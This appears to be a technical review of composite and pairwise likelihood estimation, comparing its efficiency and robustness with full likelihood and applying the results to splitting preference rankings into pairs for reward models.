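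In Engle and colleagues' tables, the full-dimensional method sometimes had a smaller root mean squared error than the pairwise method, although they write that the pairwise method had the smaller error for every portfolio size. In the simplest model with α = 0.05 and β = 0.93, the full-dimensional method did better on ten assets, with errors of 0.003 against 0.005 for α and 0.009 against 0.014 for β. On 100 assets, the pairwise method had the smaller error for α (0.003 against 0.012) but the larger error for β (0.009 against 0.004).

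These results are consistent with the theorem that a composite likelihood cannot beat a correct full likelihood in large samples. The theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and the bias of the full-dimensional method did shrink as Engle and colleagues lengthened the series. But with a realistic amount of data, an objective that avoids thousands of nuisance parameters can give more accurate estimates. A joint model of preferences that gave every annotator several parameters might have the same problem as the full-dimensional method.

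### How the loss depends on the size of the groups

Cox and Reid worked out a simple benchmark in 2004, which Varin (2016), in *Composite Likelihood Estimation*, reproduces. The data are independent groups of m Gaussian measurements with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two measurements in the same group have correlation ρ, which is the only unknown. The pairwise likelihood uses all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in each group, and its efficiency is

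(1 + (m − 1)ρ)² (1 + ρ²)² / [(1 + (m − 1)ρ²) c],

where c = (1 − ρ)²(1 + 3ρ²) + mρ(2 − 3ρ + 8ρ² − 3ρ³) + m²ρ²(1 − ρ)².

Varin's graph covers positive correlations and groups of up to ten measurements, and the efficiency there never falls below about 0.84. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives an efficiency of 0.995 for three measurements and 0.84 for ten, but 0.51 for thirty and 0.21 for a hundred. For rankings of equally good items, by contrast, the efficiency never falls below 0.75, however long the ranking.

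The pairwise likelihood does badly on long groups because of how it weights the data. When ρ is positive, each measurement is the sum of a component with variance ρ that the whole group shares and a component of its own with variance 1 − ρ. The full likelihood uses the spread of the measurements within a group to estimate 1 − ρ, which it can do more precisely when the group is longer. The pairwise likelihood gives too much weight to the shared component, and even a very long group contains only one draw of that component.

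The loss disappears if the variance is unknown as well. When the mean is known, two averages contain all the information in the data about the variance and correlation. These are the average squared measurement and the average product of two measurements from the same group. With two unknowns, both methods choose the values that match these averages, so they give the same answer. If the variance is known, there are two averages for one unknown, and the two methods weight them differently.

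Varin and colleagues list other models in which composite likelihood loses no efficiency, including two-way contingency tables and the multivariate normal distribution with every mean, variance and covariance free. In the normal case, the full-likelihood estimate of the covariance between two measurements is their sample covariance, which involves no other measurement, so splitting the data into pairs discards no information. These exceptions share a mathematical structure that most applied models lack.

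### Leaving out distant pairs

Using every available pair is often a poor choice. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value depends on the past only through the value just before it, so using only pairs of neighbouring values is fully efficient. Varin reports that adding pairs that are further apart makes the estimate steadily worse. Varin and colleagues cite similar results for repeated measurements on patients, where using only pairs of adjacent occasions works better than using all pairs.

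In *Vecchia Likelihood Approximation for Accurate and Fast Inference*, Huser, Stein and Zhong (2022) calculated the effect for a spatial model with 100 sites on a 10 × 10 grid and correlation exp(−h/5) between sites a distance h apart. The only unknown was the range, whose true value was 5. The efficiencies below are the squares of the standard deviation ratios they report.

| Largest distance between paired sites | Number of pairs | Efficiency |
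|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0.82 |
| √2 | 342 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 502 | 0.56 |
| √5 | 790 | 0.42 |
| √8 | 918 | 0.37 |

Using five times as many pairs cut the efficiency by more than half. Huser and colleagues explain that the extra terms are similar and highly dependent, so the objective counts the same information repeatedly. The same problem arises when long rankings are split into equally weighted pairs and added to a set of independent comparisons.

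Larger pieces can recover most of the lost efficiency. Vecchia's method, conditioning each site on up to four neighbours, had an efficiency of about 0.94 on the same grid. With only one neighbour it reached at most 0.61, which is worse than using the nearest pairs. But using four neighbours requires a correct model for five sites at a time instead of two.

Vecchia's method also takes longer to compute when the densities are complicated. In simulations of a max-stable process at 100 sites, fitting with the nearest pairs took about three minutes and gave a root mean squared error of 0.031 for the logarithm of the range. Vecchia's method with two neighbours reduced the error to 0.028 but took about 14 minutes, and with four neighbours it reduced the error to 0.027 but took more than three hours. The gain in accuracy looked larger on real data. Huser and colleagues fitted several versions of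 the model to yearly extremes of sea temperature at 1,043 places in the Red Sea, then scored the predictions for 105 places they had left out, with lower scores being better. Among models that let the correlation depend on direction, the best Vecchia fits scored 91.4 and the best fits based on pairs or triples scored 115.9.

It is natural to drop pairs that are far apart, and Padoan and colleagues suggested choosing the distance cutoff that minimises the estimated variance. Where there is no natural distance, *Sparse composite likelihood selection* (2021) proposes choosing automatically, by maximising a measure of efficiency minus a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Responses to a prompt have no natural distance between them either, so a method of this kind may suit them better than a cutoff.

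### A failure, and the ones nobody published

Composite likelihood can also fail badly. De Oliveira (2004), in *A simple model for spatial rainfall fields*, modelled the joint distribution of rainfall at two sites over a few days. Many sites stay dry while others receive a wide range of amounts, so the model has one part for whether it rains and another for how much. Varin and colleagues report that, in simulations, pairwise likelihood estimated very poorly how the correlation changes with distance, but they do not give figures or a cause. They also mention a study of binary data in many small groups, in which the equations for the dependence parameters often had several solutions, so the analyst had to choose among them.

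Reports of composite likelihood performing poorly are rare, but Varin and colleagues doubt that this reflects how often the method fails. They warn of a "file-drawer" problem, since such cases are "perhaps unlikely to be published", at least until somebody finds a method that works. Most of the favourable evidence consists of simulations by people who were proposing composite likelihood for the model in question. Varin and colleagues add that these simulations fix many details of the model in advance, so the results may not carry over even to slightly different models.

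Exact calculations are less open to this kind of selection because readers can extend them to unfavourable cases, as with the groups of a hundred measurements. In their comparison, Huser and colleagues were promoting a rival to pairwise likelihood, so they lacked the usual incentive and may have had the opposite one.

### What predicts a small loss

The most dependable sign that composite likelihood will be efficient is a large number of independent groups that are each fairly small. Varin reports that efficiency is usually high for such data, which most studies of patients and families produce. When the data are one long series or one map, efficiency depends on whether distant parts are nearly independent, so that they can serve as separate groups.

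The loss of efficiency also depends on what is being estimated. Varin and colleagues describe simulations of binary spatial data by Heagerty and Lele in which pairwise likelihood was efficient for mean parameters and somewhat less so for variances. A simple case shows why means are easier. If all groups have the same size and the same internal correlation, the full-likelihood estimate of a common mean is the plain average of all the measurements, and an objective that ignores the correlation gives the same estimate. Groups of unequal size need weights. Rewards resemble means because they determine how often each response wins, whereas ρ in Cox and Reid's benchmark describes the dependence itself.

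Varin also expects less loss with categorical data than with continuous data, but in Cox and Reid's calculations this depended on the correlation. They repeated their calculation for groups of ten yes-or-no measurements, made by cutting the Gaussian ones at a threshold. At an underlying correlation of 0.5, the efficiency was 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the original measurements. The efficiencies were about equal at 0.7, and at 0.9 the yes-or-no data had the lower efficiency, 0.87 compared with 0.99.

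Short rankings from many different annotators therefore look like a favourable case for composite likelihood, because the groups are small and numerous, the outcomes are binary, and the rewards behave like means. If a handful of annotators supply most of the labels, the dataset has few independent groups, however many comparisons it contains, and the high efficiencies found in studies of patients and families are a poor guide to it.

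## When ignoring the joint distribution protects an estimate

The efficiency figures so far assume that the full model is correct. If it is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate can converge to the wrong value, while an estimate from an objective that omits the faulty part may still converge to the right one. Xu and Reid (2011) proved the standard result in *On the robustness of maximum composite likelihood estimate*. Let g be the true joint distribution of one group of judgments, such as a ranking. For each piece k of the group, such as whether A is above B, let gₖ be the distribution implied by g and fₖ(θ) the distribution under the analyst's model. If exactly one value, θ₀, makes fₖ(θ₀) = gₖ for every piece, the composite estimate converges to θ₀ as the number of independent groups grows, even if no value of θ makes the model's joint distribution equal to g.

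The proof uses the fact that the expected log-probability of a piece is an average over gₖ alone. Two joint distributions with the same pieces therefore give the composite objective the same expected value at every θ, so the same θ maximizes it under both. Maximum likelihood averages over all of g, so it converges to the θ whose joint distribution is closest to g in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That θ need not be θ₀.

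A wrong joint distribution does not always harm maximum likelihood. Reid (2012), in *Composite Likelihood*, gives one example where it does and one where it doesn't. In the first, a measurement Y₃ equals Y₁ + Y₂ + bY₁Y₂ plus normal noise. Assuming that all three measurements are jointly normal in effect sets b to 0, because joint normality makes the mean of Y₃ a linear function of the other two. Modelling only the distribution of Y₃ given Y₁ and Y₂, with the product term included, gives a consistent estimate of b. In the second example, due to Arnold and Xu, the full set of measurements is not jointly normal but every smaller subset is. The pairwise estimate and the maximum likelihood estimate under the wrong normal model are nearly identical, because the normal log-likelihood uses only averages of the measurements and of products of two measurements, and the distributions of the pairs determine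 what those averages converge to.

The protection matters only if the full likelihood depends on some feature of the joint distribution that the pieces do not determine. The Plackett–Luce likelihood does, because it depends on which of three or more responses comes first.

### Half the annotators against the other half

Suppose a whole population is split between the two opposed rankings from earlier, with half the annotators ranking A ≻ B ≻ C and half ranking C ≻ B ≻ A. Every pair splits 50/50, so the Bradley–Terry model with equal rewards is exactly right for every pair, and the pairwise objective converges to equal rewards.

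For Plackett–Luce, symmetry gives A and C the same reward, which we can set to 0. Write x for exp(r_B). Each of the two rankings then has probability

1/(2 + x) × x/(1 + x).

The logarithm of this is largest where 1/x = 1/(2 + x) + 1/(1 + x), which simplifies to x² = 2. B's lead of 0.35 is therefore ln √2, and the fit predicts that B beats A 59% of the time. Collecting more data does not correct the error. With just over 100 rankings split evenly, an ordinary likelihood-ratio test would reject the hypothesis of equal rewards at the 5% level.

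The table compares the two fits with the annotators' behavior. The pairwise objective doesn't model whole rankings, so its entries for B's position come from a Plackett–Luce model using the equal rewards from the pairwise fit.

| | Annotators | Pairwise fit | Plackett–Luce fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| B comes first | 0% | 33% | 41% |
| B comes second | 100% | 33% | 34% |
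| B comes last | 0% | 33% | 24% |

Neither fit comes close to describing the rankings. The pairwise fit gets every head-to-head vote right, but it gives the same rewards as it would if all six rankings were equally common, so a reader could not tell from the rewards alone whether the population was split into two opposing camps or had no preferences at all.

The Plackett–Luce fit reflects the fact that B is nobody's last choice, which suits a developer who wants to avoid responses that many people dislike most. But B is nobody's first choice either, so a developer who wants the response that most people would pick from the three should choose A or C. The fit ranks B first whichever goal the developer has.

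The direction of the error also depends on an assumption about how people rank. Under Plackett–Luce, the annotator picks the best response first and works down. If the analyst instead assumes that annotators pick the worst response first and work up, again with logistic-type choice probabilities, the same data put B 0.35 *below* the others. The pairwise fit is the same under both assumptions, because each implies Bradley–Terry for every pair.

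The protection extends to the error bars only if the analyst estimates J from the observed rankings. In this population, the gradients for A and C always differ by 2 in one direction or the other, so the difference has variance 4. If Plackett–Luce held with equal rewards, the variance would be 2. A sandwich formula that took J from the Plackett–Luce model would give half the true variance for the gap between A and C (3.6/n instead of 7.1/n, for n annotators).

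### When the pieces are wrong as well

If no θ makes all the pieces correct, the composite estimate usually still converges. As Varin and colleagues explain, its limit is the θ that minimises the composite Kullback–Leibler divergence,

CKL(θ) = Σₖ wₖ E[log gₖ − log fₖ(θ)],

where the expectation is over the true distribution. Each term measures how far the model's distribution for one piece is from the true one, and the weights wₖ are those in the objective. The sum is zero if every piece with a positive weight is exactly right. Otherwise its minimum is a compromise between the pieces.

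In the two-camp example, the composite divergence is 0 for equal rewards and 0.03 for the Plackett–Luce fit, while the ordinary divergence for whole rankings is 1.10 and 1.07 respectively. Each method has the lower value of the divergence it minimises, so which one is more accurate depends on whether the predictions are about pairs or whole rankings.

The model for each pair can itself be wrong. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 80% of the time each. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two figures imply that A beats C 94% of the time. With equal weights, the fit predicts 72.5% for A over B and for B over C, and 87.5% for A over C, all of which are wrong. Dropping the A–C pair makes the first two predictions correct but raises the third to 94%. The fit therefore depends on the weights, and the mix of pairs in the data has the same kind of influence. If the comparisons came from separate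 annotators, they would be independent and the pairwise objective would be the full likelihood, so splitting the data into pairs would offer no protection.

Varin and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a composite likelihood gives meaningful results when no joint distribution is compatible with its pieces. Bradley–Terry pairs avoid this problem because they are always compatible with Plackett–Luce.

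This protection depends on each piece being modelled correctly, so it would help to test the pieces. *On specification tests for composite likelihood inference* (Huang, Ning and colleagues, 2015) proposes comparing two estimates of the objective's curvature. For a correctly modelled piece, the average squared gradient equals the expected curvature. Squaring each piece's gradient separately, averaging, and adding up the results should therefore give H, however strongly the pieces depend on one another. One of the paper's worked examples, which compares patients with healthy controls, uses the same formula as a Bradley–Terry reward model with linear features.

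For reward models the test has a blind spot. If a response really wins a comparison with probability p and the model predicts q, the average squared gradient exceeds the curvature by

(p − q)(1 − 2q).

This is zero if the prediction is right, but also if q is 50%. In the 70% cycle described earlier, the fit predicts 50% for every pair, so the test would never detect the error. When the same pairs recur often enough, comparing predicted and observed win rates is simpler and would show the cycle.

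### Ogden's counterexample

A composite estimate can be less robust than maximum likelihood, even though the joint distribution must be wrong whenever one of its pieces is wrong. Ogden (2016) showed this in *A Caveat on the Robustness of Composite Likelihood Estimators*.

The data in the counterexample consist of m observations on each of r items. Item i has known features xᵢ and an underlying level

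ηᵢ = βᵀxᵢ + σuᵢ,

where uᵢ is a random effect that stands for everything about the item that the features leave out. Given ηᵢ, the observations on an item are independent. The analyst assumes that the random effects are normal. In fact they follow some other distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rest of the model is correct. The aim is to estimate β, and both r and m grow.

1. With many observations on an item, the data pin down its level ηᵢ almost exactly, whatever distribution the analyst assumed for uᵢ. The gradient of the full log-likelihood approaches the one the analyst would have if the levels were known.
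2. With known levels, estimating β is an ordinary linear regression of ηᵢ on xᵢ. Least squares is the maximum likelihood method for normal errors, and it is consistent for β even if the errors are not normal. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the true β.
3. A pairwise likelihood multiplies the joint probabilities of two observations on the same item. All such pairs have the same distribution, so the expected gradient for m observations is just the expected gradient for one pair times the number of pairs. It is zero at the same parameter values whether m is 2 or 2,000.
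4. The pairwise estimate therefore converges to the value that maximum likelihood would reach with only two observations per item. Two observations say little about an item's level, so this value depends on the assumed shape of the random effects and is usually wrong.

The same argument applies to triples, or to pieces of any fixed size. It does not contradict Xu and Reid's theorem, because the probability of each pair is an average over the random effects. If the assumed distribution of the random effects is wrong, the pair probabilities are wrong too, and the theorem does not apply.

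*Robustness properties of marginal composite likelihood estimators* (Ogden, 2014) gives a simpler version with yes-or-no observations and a normal random effect whose standard deviation the analyst has fixed at the wrong value. When each piece contains a single observation, the limit of the estimate follows from the shrinkage factor in the clothing study, which is √(1 + σ²) for one random effect with standard deviation σ. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5 and the analyst fixes it at 1. The data show a coefficient of β/√1.25, the analyst multiplies it by √2, and the estimate is 26% too large. Maximum likelihood makes a similar error when each item has few observations, but the error fades as the number per item grows.

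The size of the bias depends on the parameter. In a numerical example from 2016, Ogden used yes-or-no data with skewed random effects. The pairwise estimate of the intercept was inconsistent, but the estimate of the feature's coefficient converged to within 0.01 of its true value of 1 for every group size and degree of skewness. People usually care more about the effects of features than about intercepts, and Ogden concedes that the bias may matter little in practice.

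Ogden also studied a crossed design, in which each observation pairs a member of one group with a member of another, as when a client rates a garment. The full likelihood was infeasible to compute, so Ogden compared pairwise likelihood with the Laplace approximation. With two members in each group, the pairwise estimate did better, because the Laplace approximation was badly biased even when the model was correct. With fifty in each, the Laplace estimate had much less bias than the pairwise estimate whenever the random effects were skewed.

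### Annotators who give many labels

Annotators resemble Ogden's items because each may supply hundreds of labels. Suppose they choose between a longer and a shorter response of equal quality, and each annotator has their own log-odds of choosing the longer one. Four fifths of the annotators have log-odds of −0.5, so they pick the longer response 38% of the time. The other fifth have log-odds of 2, so they pick it 88% of the time. The log-odds have mean 0 and variance 1 across annotators, but their distribution is far from normal.

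Suppose an analyst estimates the mean by assuming a normal distribution. Annotators pick the longer response 47.8% of the time overall, and an objective built from single labels can use only this share. Its estimate of the mean converges to −0.11, even with the variance set to its correct value of 1. An objective built from pairs of labels by the same annotator can also estimate the variance, but its estimate of the mean still converges to −0.10. The full likelihood can do better because 500 labels from one annotator give that person's rate of picking the longer response to within about four percentage points. Its estimate approaches the true mean of 0 as the number of labels per annotator grows.

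There are three reasons not to read this as a general argument for full likelihood in reward modelling. First, an ordinary reward model has no annotator effects, and a single label in its objective makes no claim about their distribution. In the example, a Bradley–Terry fit to this comparison would converge to a gap of −0.09, which correctly reproduces the 47.8% share. That is the right answer to the question of how often a randomly chosen annotator prefers the longer response. It is the wrong answer only for someone who wants the average of the annotators' log-odds. (With more than two responses, a mixture of annotators may produce shares that no set of rewards can match.)

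Second, the labels have to be informative about the same thing. An annotator who gives 2,000 labels has usually seen close to 2,000 different prompts. Those labels are enough to estimate a general liking for long answers quite precisely, but they provide little information about the annotator's taste on any one prompt. So a full likelihood with a separate random effect for each annotator-prompt pair would depend on the assumed distribution almost as much as the composite likelihood does.

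Third, more labels do not reduce the error from many wrong assumptions. The assumed distribution of annotator effects does matter less as we learn more about each annotator, because it stands in for that knowledge. But Plackett–Luce also assumes something about how a person forms a ranking. With one set of rewards for everybody, more rankings from each member of the two camps would leave B's spurious advantage at 0.35. Giving each annotator separate rewards could reveal the camps, but only if people ranked the same responses many times or the model could infer their tastes on one prompt from their rankings on another.

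Ogden's explanation is that maximum likelihood uses information about the links between the pieces, while composite likelihood discards it. Discarding this information helps if the assumptions about the links are wrong, but hurts if the links would have let the data override a wrong assumption inside the pieces.

### Simulations with a wrong model

Simulations could show how often each of these happens, but Varin and colleagues found few that tested robustness in detail. Wang and Williamson simulated yes-or-no data in many small groups with a misspecified correlation structure, and composite likelihood remained efficient. Liang and Qin misspecified the distribution of the explanatory variables and found little bias but somewhat more variance. Lele and Taper simulated non-normal random effects and compared a composite likelihood based on differences between measurements with restricted maximum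 likelihood, a standard method for estimating variances. The two methods performed similarly, but Varin and colleagues point out that their objectives may be nearly the same in the models tested, in which case the result provides little evidence about robustness.

Medical meta-analysis comes closer to the conditions of Xu and Reid's theorem. In *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Lambardi di San Miniato and Sartori (2021) considered studies that each report how many patients in each of two treatment groups had some event. Event rates in the two groups are correlated across studies because some studies enrol frailer patients than others. The analyst models each group's counts correctly but does not model the correlation. The simulations used three joint distributions for the two groups' event rates, with rank correlations from 0.5 to about 0.95.

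The estimates are consistent under all three, but their stated uncertainty may be wrong. Lambardi di San Miniato and Sartori used the composite likelihood in Bayes' theorem as if it were an ordinary likelihood. The resulting intervals were sound for quantities that concern one group, but for comparisons between the groups, such as the odds ratio, their coverage became less accurate as the correlation rose. Positive correlation makes the two groups' errors partly cancel in a comparison, so intervals that ignore it are too wide, unlike those for rankings.

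One standard correction, which raises the composite likelihood to a power based on the average ratio of true variance to curvature-only variance, had no effect. If the two groups' estimates are equally precise and have correlation c, the ratio is 1 + c for their sum and 1 − c for their difference, so the average is 1 and the likelihood doesn't change. Choosing the power to match the sandwich variance of the odds ratio gave accurate intervals for the odds ratio and roughly accurate ones for the difference in event rates, but made the intervals for single groups inaccurate. Rescaling and rotating the parameters to match the whole sandwich matrix worked for all three kinds of interval.

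Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Network meta-analysis made simple*, applied the same idea to trials that compare many treatments. These data are structured much like preference data. Each drug has an effect relative to a common reference, a trial estimates differences between effects, and a three-arm trial yields correlated comparisons, as a ranking of three responses does. Published trials rarely report these correlations, so Liu and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of the separate comparisons and use sandwich error bars. They report that the intervals have close to nominal coverage, but warn that the model for each comparison still has to be right. Their main application, to glaucoma drugs, is an easy case for ignoring the correlations, because 114 of its 125 trials had only two arms.

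The least favourable result comes from economics. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model* (Kleppe and Oglend, 2017) studies a model of commodity prices in which traders store goods when they expect prices to rise. Supply is unobserved and varies between periods, but tends to stay high or low for a while. The full likelihood averages over every possible history of supply, which Kleppe and Oglend did by simulation. The older composite method uses only consecutive pairs of prices.

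To test robustness, they generated prices with heavy-tailed shocks and fitted both methods as if the shocks were normal. The table gives the root mean squared errors over 100 simulated datasets of 200 years each.

| Parameter | Normal shocks: full | Normal shocks: composite | Heavy-tailed shocks: full | Heavy-tailed shocks: composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of supply | 0.0220 | 0.0300 | 0.0206 | 0.0396 |
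| Level of demand | 0.0292 | 0.0437 | 0.0265 | 0.0392 |
| Slope of demand | 0.0045 | 0.0195 | 0.0048 | 0.0212 |
| Storage loss | 0.0145 | 0.0166 | 0.0149 | 0.0203 |

The full likelihood estimated every parameter more accurately than the composite method with both kinds of shock. Heavy tails barely affected the full likelihood, and they increased its advantage for persistence and storage loss. Kleppe and Oglend conclude that any gain in robustness from the composite method was too small to make up for the lost accuracy. Each evaluation of the composite method also took more than twice as long.

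However, heavy-tailed shocks are a poor test of the protection composite likelihood is meant to give. They change the distribution of each price given the one before, so the components of the composite likelihood were wrong as well as the joint distribution. The composite method also approximated this conditional distribution with a normal one, which is inexact even when the shocks are normal. Most of its error in the slope of demand was bias that was already present without heavy tails. In a reward model, the equivalent of a wrong component would be a wrong curve linking reward gaps to win probabilities. Splitting rankings into pairs would not remove that error, because the curve appears in every term of the objective.

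## Splitting rankings into pairs without adding bias

Statisticians call the conversion of a ranking into pairs *rank breaking*. A pairwise fit that uses only some of the pairs in each ranking can converge to the wrong rewards, even when the Bradley–Terry curve is right for every pair. Only some ways of choosing the pairs cause this bias, but when they do, collecting more rankings doesn't remove it.

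### Breaking rules as graphs on positions

Zhao and Xia describe a breaking rule as a graph whose vertices are the positions in a ranking, not the responses themselves. An edge between two positions means that the analyst compares the responses in those positions, and the edge's weight is the weight of that comparison in the objective. The all-pairs rule joins every two positions with the same weight. A rule that keeps only the best and worst responses has a single edge, from the first position to the last.

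Under Plackett–Luce, with equal weights on all pairs of items, a rule for splitting rankings into pairs is consistent if and only if each position's edges to later positions are either all missing or all present with one common weight. That weight can differ between positions, so an analyst may compare only the winner with everything below it, or also compare the runner-up with everything below it at half the weight. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, relied on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and co-authors to show that such rules are consistent, and Zhao and Xia proved that no other rules are.

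Pairs of items can also have unequal weights, so that A against B counts for more than A against C. The pairs with nonzero weight must link all the items, and the weights must not depend on which item won. For example, if A and B are the only items and the analyst counts each of A's wins twice, the fitted gap between them grows by ln 2, or about 0.69.

If the judge's random errors are Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the condition for consistency is much stricter, and only the all-pairs rule with equal weights meets it. The theorem also covers other symmetric errors, as long as at least one item's errors have tails about as thin as the Gaussian's.

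### Why the winner must meet everything below it

The Plackett–Luce model fills a ranking from the top, one response at a time. Suppose A and B are both still available when the annotator picks the response for position k. A is then exp(r_A − r_B) times as likely to be picked as B, whatever else is available. Given that one of the two is picked, it is A with probability σ(r_A − r_B). This is the Bradley–Terry probability, so Bradley–Terry correctly models these conditional comparisons.

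This works only if the loser may land anywhere below position k. If the analyst counts the comparison only when the loser comes last, they discard a larger share of a strong response's defeats than of a weak one's, because a strong response that misses position k is less likely to come last.

With Gaussian errors, the other responses no longer cancel out. If A is slightly better than two other responses, then to a first approximation, comparing only the top-ranked response with the rest makes A's fitted lead 12.5% too large, and comparing only second place with third makes it 25% too small. The all-pairs rule combines the two kinds of comparison in the right proportion, so these two biases cancel.

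Zhao and Xia's proof for three items uses the symmetry of the errors, which means that reversing every ranking has the same effect as reversing the sign of every reward. So if a rule with weights x, y and z on the first–second, second–third and first–third edges is consistent, the rule with x and y swapped must be too. Adding the two rules gives the first–second and second–third edges a weight of x + y each, and the first–third edge a weight of 2z. If x + y and 2z differed, subtracting a multiple of the all-pairs rule would leave only the first–third edge, which gives an inconsistent estimate by itself. Therefore x + y must equal 2z, and a separate argument about the tails of the errors rules out everything except x = y = z.

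### Best against worst

The simplest failure is the single edge from first to last. Let A, B and C have strengths 2, 1 and 1, where a strength is the exponential of a reward. Under Plackett–Luce, the six rankings have these probabilities:

- A ≻ B ≻ C and A ≻ C ≻ B: 1/4 each
- B ≻ A ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B: 1/6 each
- B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ B ≻ A: 1/12 each

Keeping only the top and bottom of each ranking biases the fit. A beats B in the ranking A ≻ C ≻ B, which has probability 1/4, and B beats A in B ≻ C ≻ A, which has probability 1/12. The odds are therefore 3 to 1 for A against B. They are also 3 to 1 for A against C, and even for B against C. The fit converges to strengths of 3, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, so the log-odds gap between A and B is 1.10 instead of the true 0.69.

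The extra factor comes from the bottom of the ranking. A is twice as likely as B to come first. C takes second place half the time when A comes first, but only a third of the time when B does. Multiplying 2 by (1/2)/(1/3) gives 3.

The same six probabilities give the limit for any other rule.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Fitted strength of A (true value 2) | Fitted gap (true value 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
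| All three | 2 | 0.69 |
| First against second and third | 2 | 0.69 |
| Second against third | 2 | 0.69 |
| First against third | 3 | 1.10 |
| First and second, each against third | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| First against second, second against third | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| First against second | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The fifth row can arise without anyone deciding to drop pairs. If an annotator marks two responses as good and one as bad, the two good responses are tied, so the only comparisons left are those of each good response with the bad one. In the sixth row, a developer keeps only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, perhaps to avoid redundant pairs.

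Best-against-worst selection distorts fitted strengths more as lists get longer. If one response has strength 2 and the other K − 1 have strength 1, the fitted strength of the better one is K. With five responses, the fitted gap in log strength is ln 5, or 1.61, and the model predicts that the better response beats any given other 83% of the time, when the true figure is 67%.

Best-against-worst selection stretches some gaps more than others. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the true gap is 0.69 both between A and B and between B and C, but the selection turns these into 1.20 and 0.88. Multiplying every gap by the same number would do no harm in best-of-N sampling, which depends on the order of the scores. In RLHF, it would weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

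Checking the fit would not reveal the problem. If rankings of three responses A, B and C follow Plackett–Luce, the best–worst pairs follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but with the wrong strengths. A's fitted strength is proportional to s_A(s_A + s_B)(s_A + s_C), where s_A, s_B and s_C are the true strengths, and B's and C's follow the same pattern. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out best–worst pairs would therefore find its probabilities perfectly calibrated, even though they would be too extreme for an ordinary pair of responses.

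People still like best–worst pairs because a single comparison can keep most of a ranking's information. When five responses are nearly equal, the best–worst pair is only one of ten comparisons, but it contains about 80% of the whole ranking's information on small differences in reward, once the analyst corrects the scale. All ten pairs together contain 92%. With three nearly equal responses, the best–worst pair loses nothing compared with all three pairs, because the middle response has one win and one loss and contributes a gradient of zero. Best–worst pairs can therefore show which response is better with few comparisons, but they can be poor at estimating how much better it is.

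### Choosing pairs safely

Discarding close calls also selects by outcome. Suppose the difference an annotator perceives is the true gap plus logistic noise, and the annotator records a strong preference when this difference exceeds 1 in either direction. With a true gap of 0.69, the annotator strongly prefers A 42% of the time and B 16% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit to the strong preferences alone gives a gap of 1.00. As the threshold rises, the fitted gap approaches twice the true one. The model with learned cut-points avoids this inflation because it keeps the weak preferences and assigns them their own probability.

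Selecting pairs adds no bias when the selection doesn't depend on the judgments used as labels. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses such a scheme to test whether two populations have the same preferences. The scheme groups the rankings without using their contents, then assigns each ranking a fixed set of non-overlapping pairs so that every pair of items appears at least once in each group. Picking a few pairs at random from each complete ranking also adds no bias. Hard pairs can be selected by some other measure, as Lv and colleagues did when they kept the two best research reports on each question, provided the experts' votes did not determine which two were best.

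This suggests that a developer can remove the bias from best–worst data by using the ranking to choose the two responses and then asking for a fresh comparison of them. If the noise in the new judgment is independent of the noise in the ranking, the new label follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability regardless of how the developer chose the pair. This requires only one more judgment per ranking, though the response ranked worst may win the new comparison.

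If a fresh label is impossible, the analyst can model how the pair was selected. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) assumes that Plackett–Luce generates a full ranking and that a second random process, with its own parameters, determines which two positions are observed. For best–worst data the second process is known, so the analyst can write down the probability that A comes first and B last. But that probability depends on the rewards of the responses in between, so the dataset has to keep those responses.

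### What preference datasets keep

InstructGPT's developers met both of the conditions above by keeping all the pairs from each ranking, but much academic work does not keep them all. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) write that many alignment studies use a reward model to score several responses to each prompt and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring, citing four examples from 2024 and 2025. These studies mostly concern methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs without fitting a separate reward model. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, with an implied reward computed from how much more likely training has made a response.

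The 3-to-1 calculation does not apply directly to those datasets, because a scoring model gives a response the same score every time. A either always beats B or never does, so there is no finite log-odds gap for the selection to exaggerate. The selection still changes which pairs are used in the fit. Pukdee and colleagues showed that the mix of pairs affects the answer whenever the pair model is wrong, and a smooth curve is wrong for a judge that never varies. The calculation does apply to people, and to AI judges whose verdicts change between runs. The repeated trials in *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggest that such judges are not rare.

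### Efficiency against robustness

Under Plackett–Luce many rules are consistent, so an analyst can look for the most efficient one. Khetan and Oh recommend weighting each comparison by 1 divided by the number of items below the winner. The eight comparisons from the first choice in a list of nine then count as much in total as the single comparison between the last two items, instead of eight times as much. In their simulation, each user saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked the top few, and the rewards were spread between −2 and 2. Weighting the pairs this way was as accurate as maximum likelihood and more accurate than weighting them equally.

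The improvement is easy to calculate when all rewards are equal. For rankings of nine items, their weights raise the efficiency from 0.875 to 0.97. Weighting each comparison by one over the number of items still available, including the winner, raises it to 1. With three items, both of the first choice's comparisons get weight 1/3 and the last comparison gets 1/2. Doubling the resulting gradients gives exactly those of the full likelihood at equal rewards.

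A splitting rule that reproduces the full likelihood's gradient is also as sensitive as the full likelihood to a wrong model of how people rank. The all-pairs rule with equal weights includes A against B in every ranking, wherever the two are ranked, so it requires only the head-to-head probabilities to be right. Every other rule includes or reweights the pair depending on where A and B are ranked, so it depends on the distribution of whole rankings.

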